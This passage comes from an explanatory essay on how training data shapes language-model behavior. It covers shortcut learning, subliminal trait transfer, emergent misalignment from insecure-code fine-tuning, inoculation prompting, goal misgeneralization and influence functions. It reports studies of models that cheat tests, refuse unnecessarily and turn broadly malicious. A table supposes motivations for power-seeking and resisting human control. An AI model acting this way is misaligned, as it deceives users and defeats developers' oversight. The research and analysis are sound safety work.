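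Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained ELECTRA-Small, a small language model, on the full premise-hypothesis pairs, and it reached 89.4% accuracy. The same architecture trained on the hypotheses alone still reached 61.6%, compared with 33.3% for chance. The hypotheses contain cues to the correct label because of the habits of the people who wrote them. An easy way to write a false sentence is to deny that anyone is there, and the phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times among the false hypotheses and in no others. For true hypotheses, writers often replaced a specific word with a general one, so "a dog" became "an animal". For uncertain ones, they guessed at people's intentions, as in "the man is practicing".

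Román Jaimes argues that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably comes from such cues rather than from reasoning about both sentences. But the 61.6% comes from a different model, which had only those cues to learn from. The result shows that the data contain usable cues, but not whether the model trained on full pairs used them. That model might have answered the same questions correctly by comparing the two sentences.

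He also tested whether the full model used the premise. He took pairs whose hypotheses contained a strong cue and had language models rewrite the premise, but not the hypothesis, so that the correct answer changed. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer both times and never get both right. Before any corrective training, the full model got both right in 63.5% of cases. It must therefore have used the premise for most of these pairs, despite the cue. In the other 36.5%, it may have followed the cue or misunderstood one of the premises.

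Researchers have run similar tests on models that answer questions about images. According to *MIRAGE* (2026), four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average when the images were missing. These tests compare the same model with and without images, so they show that it can answer many of the questions from the text. It may still use the image when there is one. According to *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), some models can also score well without an image because they give the same answer every time and that answer happens to be common.

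A low score without the image doesn't show that a model uses the image well. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved only 2 of 85 visual puzzles without the image, which suggests that the text contains almost no clues to the answers. With the image and its highest reasoning setting, it solved 9 (about 11%), while people solved 96% on average. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) combines several changes, such as removing the video, removing the question and shuffling the answer options, because each change tests for only some of the possible cues.

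### Regularities that no single document contains

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied a link between a sentence's grammar and its subject area, a cue that is harder for a reader to notice than a single word such as "nobody". The paper describes grammar as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb.

For their main experiment, the researchers built 21,606 training examples from facts in Wikipedia. The facts belonged to 17 categories, such as birthplaces and film directors, in four subject areas. Each category had its own grammatical pattern, and the wording was always neutral. For countries, a sentence might state that Paris "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" France. The researchers fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2, an open language model, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Then they tested whether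 the models could complete the facts both in sentences with the usual pattern and in sentences with a pattern from another subject area. The table gives the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Test sentence | Usual pattern | Pattern from another area |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording as in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
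| Paraphrase with different grammar | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The model had to connect the same pairs, such as Paris and France, in both columns, so the surrounding sentence would have made no difference if the model had only memorized the pairs. It also did as well with antonyms as with synonyms, even though the antonyms changed the sentence's meaning. Increasing the model's size didn't help much. With the wording from training, accuracy fell by 0.51 in the smallest model, 0.41 in the middle one and 0.54 in the largest.

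Grammar alone was not enough, however. Shaib and colleagues open with an example of a model answering "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" But in this experiment, models gave the right answer at most 24% of the time when random words filled the usual grammatical pattern. They seem to have relied on both grammar and familiar kinds of words.

Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions. When they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, OLMo 2's accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets was 0.85 with familiar patterns and 0.48 with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 with both. They also found that borrowed patterns could change whether a model refused a request. These results are weaker evidence than those of the main experiment. The researchers didn't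 have access to the exact training data, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording. Some of the gap may therefore only reflect that certain instructions are harder than others. They also couldn't confirm whether GPT-4o and Llama 4 trained on FlanV2.

The main experiment is more useful for understanding training logs, because Shaib and colleagues knew exactly what the data contained. Each training sentence links one pair of names in plain words. The regularity is a property of the whole collection, in which a grammatical pattern is far more common in one subject area than in the data overall. Each category has about 1,270 examples, so deleting any one of them would leave the regularity almost unchanged. A developer with the complete log could find it by counting, but only after deciding to count grammatical patterns. The 57 part-of-speech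 tags that Shaib and colleagues used allow nearly two trillion sequences of seven tags, though most never occur.

Similar regularities arise by accident when developers combine data sets. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Tülu 3, an open model with public fine-tuning data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of these uses are in a single set of coding problems. The finished model sometimes responds to formally worded requests with code that nobody asked for. This can happen even if every coding example is sound. Within a collection of coding problems alone, formal wording wouldn't have predicted code, because every request called for code. The correlation appeared only when the developers mixed in other data with plainer requests.

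A small set of examples can have a similar effect. Only 220 of Tülu 3's 940,000 fine-tuning prompts trained it to name its creator, but it sometimes names the same creator for other companies' models.

### Does "shortcut" only mean a regularity that people dislike?

Some researchers object that whether a pattern counts as a shortcut depends on what designers want. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that image networks use patterns too faint for people to notice, and that these patterns help identify objects in new photographs. Training favors features that predict the label, whether or not people would use them. On this view, a network that uses texture has made no mistake, and its designers failed to specify that they wanted it to use shape.

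*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a feature as spurious if it adds information about the answer during training, beyond what the core feature provides, but adds none in deployment. Shortcut learning means relying on such a feature. The definition doesn't mention intentions, so whether a network is using a shortcut is a factual question, but the answer can depend on where the network is deployed. Similarly, courting anything large, golden brown and bumpy did male jewel beetles in Western Australia no harm until there were beer bottles there.

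The cues that models use are often reliable. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tests whether models judge the layout of a scene from simple properties of the picture, such as which object looks taller. For four of the five relations tested, the simple cue gives the right answer for 82–99% of statements about randomly arranged scenes. Dan accepts that relying on such cues would be sensible for most natural images.

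The objection is therefore right that a shortcut need not be a malfunction. But some failures would count as mistakes however we describe what the designers wanted. Murray and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. There is also a fact about which regularity a model uses, whatever people call that regularity. The dog and cat network relied on fur color to identify cats, and this would be just as true if its designers had wanted it to.

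### Do larger models and more varied data remove shortcuts?

Many of these experiments used small networks or narrow data, so larger models trained on more varied data might not have the same problem. *CueClash* tests this with recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each item pairs a computer-generated scene of cubes, spheres and other simple objects with a true or false statement. Dan chose the items so that the simple cue is right exactly half the time. In one scene, a cube near the viewer looks more than twice as wide as a gap farther away, but it is narrower and would fit. All three models answered that it wouldn't fit. When Dan added a map of the scene from above, they all answered that it would.

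With little reasoning, the three models were 18 to 37 percentage points more accurate when the cue was right than when it was wrong. GPT-5.5's accuracy at medium difficulty, for example, was 96% with correct cues and 61% with misleading ones. Part of the gap may exist because the items with misleading cues were also harder in other ways for two of the five relations. Without these two relations, the gaps were 7 to 29 points. The models understood the questions, since they answered 99–100% correctly when given the objects' coordinates and exact definitions. They were also less accurate on real photographs where a usually reliable cue was misleading.

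Some results also support the objection. Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest gaps and hardly used apparent height as a cue for real height. With more reasoning, its gap on questions about fitting through openings fell from 32 points to 10, and GPT-5.5 improved from 33% to 57% on the misleading questions of this kind. These improvements suggest that the models had learned more than one way to answer, and that the regularity a model uses may depend on its settings as well as its training.

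Murray and colleagues found a similarly mixed pattern when they searched automatically for prompts that trigger behavior in the wrong context. The search produced 75 prompts for each model and behavior. Of the prompts meant to make the model wrongly contradict the user, 52% worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, 39% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and 9% on Opus 4.5, the largest. All of the prompts for unnecessary refusals worked on Haiku and Sonnet, but only 1% worked on Opus. For unnecessary code, however, Opus did slightly worse than Haiku, at 32% compared with 28%. These figures are the search's success rates, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures. The three models probably differ in their training data as well as their size.

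Fine-tuning can also teach fairly large models to use new cues. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance were correlated with particular ratings. They then tried seven methods of training a model to give consistent answers across different samples or wordings, which had little overall effect on the models' use of the cue. They excluded runs in which the model hadn't learned to use the cue, so their results don't show how often fine-tuning fails to teach one to larger models.

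In some cases, a model's capacity affects which regularity it uses. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to judge whether the sum of a list of whole numbers was odd or even. A model could take a shortcut by checking only whether the largest number was odd or even. When the shortcut was right in 90% of the training examples, 77% of the two-layer models eventually reached perfect accuracy on a test where it was misleading, while one-layer models kept using the shortcut.

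Surprisingly, none of the two-layer models succeeded when the shortcut was right only half of the time. The shortcut is useless here at that rate, so those models presumably failed because the task was too hard to learn directly. Learning the shortcut first seems to have helped the other models find the true rule. A shortcut won't always help, since *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves for another simple task that an easy spurious feature dominates a harder true one if the correlation is strong enough.

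In Lim and colleagues' formula, the weights depend on each cluster's share of the data, so ten times as much data from the same sources would not change them. Raising the rare cluster's share from 5% to 20% would raise its weight from 0.50 to 0.80 but barely change the common cluster's weight. More varied data therefore helps when it adds cases in which the cue does not predict the right answer.

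Murray and colleagues tested this with Tülu 3's training data, which contain about 250 questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model had learned to reject these, but it also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The researchers trained new models, varying the number of false-premise questions and adding correctly answered questions about real inventors. Removing the false-premise questions made the new models less likely to reject true facts, and so did adding the questions about real inventors.

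Other kinds of training can also change how much a network relies on each regularity. Hermann and colleagues found that a network already trained on ImageNet was less affected by the backgrounds in pictures of birds. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still rely mostly on texture, but that language guidance during training makes them rely more on shape.

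Developers have to know which cue to balance before they can add balancing examples, though. Murray and colleagues could add them for inventions because they had already found the mistake. Removing one cue can also leave others in place. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) balanced its logic problems so that simple counts of tokens and properties of the underlying graph no longer predicted the answer well, but acknowledges that nonlinear models might still learn more complicated cues.

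## Can the same documents give models different traits and goals?

Fur color and phrases such as "nobody is" affect how a model answers one kind of question, but a trait like honesty or an old-fashioned outlook affects its answers on many subjects, including ones absent from its fine-tuning data. In several experiments since 2025, researchers trained models on the same or nearly the same documents, and the models ended up with different traits.

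### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls. They put the instruction in the system prompt, a standing message that comes before anything the user writes. This model, the teacher, then continued thousands of short lists of numbers. The researchers discarded any answer that contained more than numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning. Such students also mention owls when answering everyday questions, according to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026).

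Someone who read the student's training data would find only lists such as 654, 823, 571, and would probably predict that the student would get better at continuing lists and otherwise stay the same. A teacher without the owl instruction writes somewhat different numbers, but people can't interpret the difference. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to detect the trait in the data, and the models couldn't do so reliably.

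Skills can pass between models in this way too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used a teacher model that counted the letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. A student from the same base model got better at counting letters after training on the teacher's answers to instructions unrelated to counting. A control student trained on answers from the unmodified base model stayed at 26.6%. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

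### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about an idealized case, in which the teacher and the student start with the same weights and each take one small training step. The kernel explains why it holds. Suppose the teacher's step raises its output on a question $q$ about owls. This also changes its output on a list of numbers $n$, in proportion to the kernel between $q$ and $n$. The student then takes a step that moves its own output on the list toward the teacher's, which changes its output on the owl question in proportion to the same kernel:

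$$\Delta f_{\text{student}}(q) \approx \eta_S\,k(q, n) \times \eta_T\,k(n, q) = \eta_S\,\eta_T\,k(q, n)^2$$

Here $\eta_T$ and $\eta_S$ are the learning rates of the teacher and the student, and the teacher's loss derivative is set to −1 for simplicity. The result can't be negative because the kernel is squared. If both rates are 0.1 and the kernel is 5, the teacher's output on the list rises by 0.5 and the student's output on the owl question rises by 0.25. If the kernel is −1, the teacher's output on the list falls by 0.1, but imitating that fall still raises the student's output on the owl question by 0.01.

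A student with different starting weights has a different kernel, so the square becomes a product of two different numbers. If the kernels are unrelated, that product is negative about as often as positive, so the effects of many lists tend to cancel.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) works out a version for networks with many outputs and shows that a component of this kind survives when training takes many steps. The paper uses a simple setting from the original study, in which a teacher learns to recognize handwritten digits. The student never trains on digits, only on matching some extra outputs of the teacher on images of random noise, but it becomes much better than chance at recognizing digits.

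The theorem guarantees the direction of the student's change but not its size, and it doesn't rule out transfer between different models. Early tests with language models found no such transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports training Olmo models on numbers generated by a Qwen model, and Qwen models on numbers from an Olmo model, to test whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers would transfer. The largest gain over the untrained student was 1.3 percentage points, and four of the six trained students showed a weaker preference than the untrained one.

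*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found a more gradual pattern, using small Pythia models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. The table shows the share of students that gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and how far these students typically exceeded their matched controls.

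| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain of those students |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, though it makes a large difference. The second row is the most relevant to training logs. Those teachers and students began with the same weights and trained on the same corpus, so a list of documents would not distinguish them. Changing only the order of the documents removed most of the effect. However, these are small models, and many of the strongest results between different models came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability.

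Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number occurred. In the Pythia models, 40–92% of the effect remained, compared with 5–36% in a group of Olmo models. For Pythia, a reader could therefore find much of what carried the preference by counting how often each number appears. But those counts wouldn't link any number to an animal, because that link exists only in the models.

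### Insecure code, and the same code on request

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in early 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that had security flaws and gave no warning about them. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of unrelated questions, such as how to make a quick buck, while the original model gave none. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

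Betley and colleagues also built a control data set that kept exactly the same code in the answers but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason. In an example from *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a user who wants a profile form explains that they are testing a security scanner. Models trained on the control data set did not become broadly misaligned.

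A reader of either data set would probably have predicted, correctly, that the model would write insecure code, but few would have predicted the remarks about Nazis. The comparison also shows that a log of only the answers would omit what made the difference, even though fine-tuning of this kind usually computes the loss only on the answers.

The control models were somewhat affected too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the ordinary questions. But when they presented the same questions as material for a class, with a note about legitimate purposes like those in the training data, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. At least for GPT-4.1, the changed requests had partly limited when the trait appeared instead of preventing it.

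The effect also occurs with documents that aren't code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports more misalignment after training on bad advice in other fields than after training on insecure code. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, so a reader who judged the documents by how alarming they looked would have predicted the opposite.

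### The same fine-tuning data in different models

Whether emergent misalignment occurs also depends on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicates it in GPT-4o, with a rise of 13.4 percentage points on a test of alignment. But the paper also cites another study that found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code.

These models differ in many ways, so Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, made a closer comparison. They took checkpoints from a single pretraining run and fine-tuned each one on the same insecure code. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others became slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly over the run. All the checkpoints had trained on randomly shuffled text from the same mixture, so the later ones had not switched to a different kind of document.

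Wen and colleagues found equally abrupt changes in other tests. In one, the answers to a few example sums were 1, 2, 3, and the model had to solve the next sum instead of continuing the pattern. The largest Olmo 3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its pretraining loss appeared stable throughout. They suggest that the internal features a model needs for such generalization can break and recover as it trains on new text, but they have not shown this for the fine-tuning results.

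Developers can also change how far a trait spreads by choosing which part of the network to train. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe medical advice and measured unsafe answers on other subjects. Across models and common settings, the two rates followed a regular relationship:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{medical}})$$

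The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 2.3% becomes −2. The slope $\beta$ measures how strongly the behavior spreads. Training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63 for advice on home repairs, and training only the last three gave 0.37. Suppose a model starts with 2.3% unsafe answers on both medicine and home repairs, and training raises the medical rate to 50%. A slope of 0.63 would put the rate for home repairs at about 23%, and a slope of 0.37 would put it at about 10%.

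Settings such as the learning rate mostly moved the models along the same line. Choosing which layers to train had little effect on how far excessive flattery spread, so it isn't a general remedy. But for unsafe advice, the documents were the same, so a log would also have to include which weights the developer allowed to change.

### Changing the instruction and keeping the answers

Betley and colleagues' control data suggested a way to prevent unwanted traits. In inoculation prompting, developers keep the training answers unchanged but add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, then remove that instruction when they use the model.

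In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in all capital letters, and the model normally learned to do both. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. When they added an instruction to use capitals, it learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

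A likely reason is that the instruction reduces the loss derivative. If it raises the probability of a Spanish first word from 0.001 to 0.95, training's push toward that word falls from 0.999 to 0.05, and the habit is less likely to spread to other situations.

Tan and colleagues also found that adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training on insecure code greatly reduced emergent misalignment. Someone who found this sentence in front of thousands of insecure programs would probably predict a more malicious model. The effect depended on the instruction's meaning, since a prompt describing code with subtle errors also reduced misalignment, while a similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not.

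The effect of an instruction can also depend on earlier training. Tan and colleagues first taught a smaller model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, though it hadn't worked before. The same second-stage documents therefore had different effects on two versions of one model. The result was less consistent for another character, Alice, who wrote in capitals.

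In a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to programming answers that cheated by returning the one value the visible test checked for. They added instructions to write code that works only on that test. With two of the four instructions, the trained model later wrote more correct programs than it had before training, even though every training answer cheated. On restaurant reviews like those Africa and Mani used, an instruction to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance prevented most of the damage from this shortcut.

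Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that produced more of the unwanted behavior before training usually worked better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. This fits the loss-derivative explanation. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better for reducing flattery than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

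### A few facts and a whole outlook

In another study from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for bird species. It then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and named the electrical telegraph as an important recent invention. They also trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless facts that match Adolf Hitler's life, such as a liking for the composer Wagner, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The questions about these facts all asked for answers in an unusual format. When later questions used that format, the model often answered as Hitler. In a replication by Dubiński and colleagues, the model gave his name 31% of the time.

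No single fact identifies Hitler, since many people like Wagner, for example. But if each fact were true of one person in five and the facts were independent, ten facts together would match only about one person in ten million. A careful reader could therefore have found the pattern in this data set by considering the facts together.

The bird names are harder to interpret because the fine-tuning data fit at least two descriptions of the assistant. It might only know old names for certain birds, or it might be someone from the period when people used those names. The data don't mention telegraphs, so the model presumably connects the names with the 19th century because much of the pretraining text that used them came from then.

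Dubiński and colleagues tried to inoculate models against the Hitler facts by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. This usually worked when they later left the instruction out. When they included it, nearly all answers gave Hitler's name, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes had the same effect. Here too, the changed training made the trait conditional rather than removing it.

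*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can predict such effects. Machine learning researchers examined 64 data sets and tried to identify a behavior that each one caused. They were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing, while a leading language model was right in 86%. Ye and colleagues had searched for data with surprising effects, so people would probably do better on ordinary data. Still, the language model's score means that many of these documents contained evidence that people missed. The language model may have had an advantage because it had learned many of the same associations as the trained models from similar text.

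### Get the coin or go right

Some traits are goals, meaning that a system keeps acting to bring about the same outcome when circumstances change. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed how hard it can be to infer a goal from training. They used reinforcement learning to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The only reward was for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, agents often ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding obstacles as skillfully as before.

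Every level and reward in the training log fits the goal of getting the coin, but fits going right or reaching the wall at the end of the level equally well. The reward depended only on the coin, just as the holes in Sober's toy select only for size, but we can't tell from this what the agents responded to.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in a few percent of the training levels. In 2023 Stuart Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent that went for the coin in the changed levels without receiving any new rewards there. In 2025 Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that agents trained on randomly drawn levels of small grid worlds could still learn the wrong goal when few levels separated it from the right one. Agents were less likely to learn the wrong goal when the training methods chose levels where they fell furthest short of the reward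 they could have earned, because these methods used the rare distinguishing levels more. The set of possible levels was the same, so the training method affected which goal the agents learned.

### Which motivations does training favor?

The behavioral selection model, which AI safety researchers proposed in December 2025 and clarified in 2026, applies similar reasoning to more capable AI systems. It treats an AI system's behavior as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are internal computations that affect its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that led to rewarded actions. A motivation is a pattern that favors actions it predicts will bring about a certain outcome. To estimate whether training will favor a motivation, researchers work out what behavior it would cause and whether that behavior would help the motivation keep its influence on the system.

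Suppose a developer rewards a coding model for passing tests, some of which are wrong. The table compares four motivations the model might have, assuming it understands its situation well.

| Motivation | Behavior in training | Possible behavior later |
|---|---|---|
| Getting reward | Passes all tests, even wrong ones | Finds new ways to get high scores |
| Gaining power for some long-term goal | The same, to avoid changes to its goal | Resists human control |
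| A mix of narrow habits that earn reward | The same | Depends on the habits |
| Doing what the user wants | Refuses to satisfy wrong tests and loses some reward | Helps the user |

The first three motivations earn equal rewards, so selection on behavior doesn't favor any of them over the others. Which one a model learns then depends on priors, meaning everything else that makes a motivation more or less likely, such as habits from pretraining, simplicity and how much computation the motivation needs. Some researchers argue that power-seeking is likely because so many long-term goals would lead to it. Others object that counting goals is meaningless without evidence about which ones neural networks tend to learn. The objection seems right, since there are also countless ways to fit any data set badly, and networks rarely learn them.

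How often a pattern occurs at the start can also matter, as it did for the two problem-solving methods in the earlier example. A rare pattern takes longer to spread, and in that time the model's usual approach may improve enough to remove the pattern's advantage. More varied tasks could help a general pattern spread, such as reasoning about what the grader will reward, because practice on one task would strengthen it for the others.

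The 2026 clarification compares AI systems to people, who share most of their ancestral past but differ in how much they seek status, take risks or want children. These differences lead to very different lives in modern conditions. The clarification also emphasizes that its model leaves out reflection and culture, which shape much of human motivation and may come to shape the motivations of AI systems. This is a serious gap for systems that can revise their own plans over long periods. For ordinary training runs, the model is useful mainly because it separates what training rewards from what training leaves undecided.

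### Characters learned in pretraining

In February 2026, Anthropic's *The persona selection model* proposed a more specific account of the prior. A model that predicts text well must be able to simulate the people and characters who appear in it. According to this account, later training mostly refines one of these characters, the Assistant, rather than replacing it with a new kind of thing. Training the model to cheat on coding tasks makes it more likely to simulate the sort of person who cheats, who may be malicious in other ways.

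The idea resembles updating odds on evidence, though gradient descent does not actually perform this calculation. Suppose pretraining makes a helpful assistant 99% likely and a malicious one 1% likely. The helpful one puts unrequested security flaws in 2% of its programs, and the malicious one in 60%. Each insecure program multiplies the odds of the malicious assistant by 30, so its probability rises to about 23% after one program and 90% after two. If the user asks for the flaws, both would provide them about equally often, so the odds would hardly change. This would explain why the requests mattered so much in Betley and colleagues' control data.

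But a careless programmer would also write insecure code. If careless and malicious characters write it equally often, even a million examples won't change the relative odds of the two. Those odds depend on pretraining, so someone who reads only the fine-tuning data has to guess them.

The persona account fits the insecure code, the inoculation prompts and the bird names. It explains subliminal learning less well, because a list of numbers doesn't describe any particular kind of character and the effect depends strongly on the base model. The account may also be too flexible. Tan and colleagues found emergent misalignment after training on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. A hostile, contrarian character could explain this, but the result would be better evidence for the account if someone had predicted it beforehand. The account also has trouble explaining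 the checkpoints that became slightly safer after training on insecure code, unless their stock of characters changed just as abruptly.

The two models are compatible if personas supply the prior and rewards then strengthen some motivations over others. They could conflict as developers use more reinforcement learning, which might favor motivations unlike those of any character in the pretraining text. Anthropic is confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that this will continue with longer training.

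### What a log rules out about goals

A log that includes the model's attempts and scores can provide strong evidence against some hypotheses about its goals. An agent that reliably reaches the coin at the right end of every level is not trying to go left. If a coding model still satisfies incorrect tests late in training, any desire it has to do what users want doesn't control its behavior on those tasks.

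Low reward alone is weaker evidence that a model lacks a goal. The model may never have tried the behavior that would have earned more, or training may have stopped before a better-rewarded motivation replaced it. A motivation that rarely affected behavior in training would also have reduced reward only slightly, even if it becomes important later.

A log can't show which of several goals a model learned if they all would have led to the same actions in every recorded situation. Adding more situations of the same kind doesn't help. In another million ordinary CoinRun levels, for example, the coin would still be on the right, so an agent that seeks the coin would still look like one that just moves right. Auditors who look for hidden goals therefore need situations in which the candidate goals would lead to different actions.

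Reading the training log can sometimes help people choose what to test. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to their standard questions, but when they changed a road trip in one question to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Someone who had read the recipes could have thought to ask about fishing.

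The owl lover's numbers contain no such clue, but a log could record where they came from. If the log included the teacher's instruction to love owls, a developer who knew about subliminal learning could ask the student about animals. The size of the effect would still be hard to predict. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer bears by fine-tuning them on documents with statements about how much people love bears. When the statements came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teachers passed on much less of the preference, even though their own preferences were about equally strong.

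## Can attribution methods measure how much each document counted?

The effective training distribution for a behavior gives every document a weight, but training logs don't contain those weights. Training data attribution methods try to estimate them from the model and its data. Researchers can check the estimates by retraining the model without some of the documents, and several groups did so in 2026.

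### Leaving one document out

Leave-one-out retraining measures a document's importance by what happens without it. A developer removes document $z$, trains the model again from the start, and compares the two models on a query $q$, such as a question with a particular answer:

$$\text{effect of } z \text{ on } q = L(q; w_{-z}) - L(q; w)$$

Here $w$ denotes the weights after training on every document, $w_{-z}$ the weights after training without document $z$, and $L$ the loss. If the difference is positive, the model predicts the answer less well without the document, so the document supported that answer. Computing the difference for each of the 332 million documents in the Open-1B corpus would take 332 million more training runs.

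Retraining without a document has problems beyond the computation it requires. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result depends heavily on randomness in retraining and tends to miss the effects of groups of documents. If two documents state the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, so both would score zero even if the model could not have learned the fact with both removed. In the extreme case of Learners A and B, removing any one training example would leave the final weights the same, although the examples together taught each learner everything it knows.

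### The influence function

In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted a method from statistics that avoids the retraining. Suppose training has brought the average loss to its lowest point. Each document still pulls the weights in some direction, but the pulls cancel out. Removing one document upsets the balance, and the weights drift until the remaining pulls cancel again. The influence function estimates this drift and its effect on the query:

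$$L(q; w_{-z}) - L(q; w) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ is the pull on the weights left unbalanced when the document is removed. The Hessian $H$ records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the weights shift more in directions where the loss is flatter, so a tenth of the curvature means ten times the shift. The factor $1/n$ appears because the document is one of $n$. The gradient $\nabla L(q)$ converts the shift into a change in the loss on the query.

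For example, suppose a model has one weight and must match ten numbers, with half the squared difference as its loss. The numbers average 5, so the best weight is 5. For one of the numbers, 14, the gradient of the loss is 5 − 14 = −9. The curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 14 will move the weight by −9/10 = −0.9, to 4.1. The other nine numbers average 4.0. The estimate is slightly off because the formula treats removing an example as a tiny reduction in how much it counts.

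Without the Hessian, the score would be the kernel between the document and the query at the end of training, multiplied by both loss derivatives and divided by $n$. Some low-compute attribution methods use little more than this.

The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction around it. Large networks usually violate both assumptions. Developers stop training before that point, and around the final weights the loss is flat in some directions and curves downward in others. For learners A and B, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the training loss, so the Hessian has no inverse. Each learner's position along that flat direction determines which input it relies on.

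Researchers usually deal with this by damping, which means adding a small positive number to every curvature. The inverse then exists, but the formula estimates something slightly different. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, therefore interpret their scores as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct forecast of what retraining without it would do.

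The Hessian also has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 2.6 billion billion entries for Open-1B. A popular approximation called K-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two much smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it replaces a trillion entries with two million. EK-FAC refines K-FAC. TrackStar estimates the curvature from compressed gradients, and GradSim, the simplest method, ignores curvature.

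### Removing a property and then looking for it

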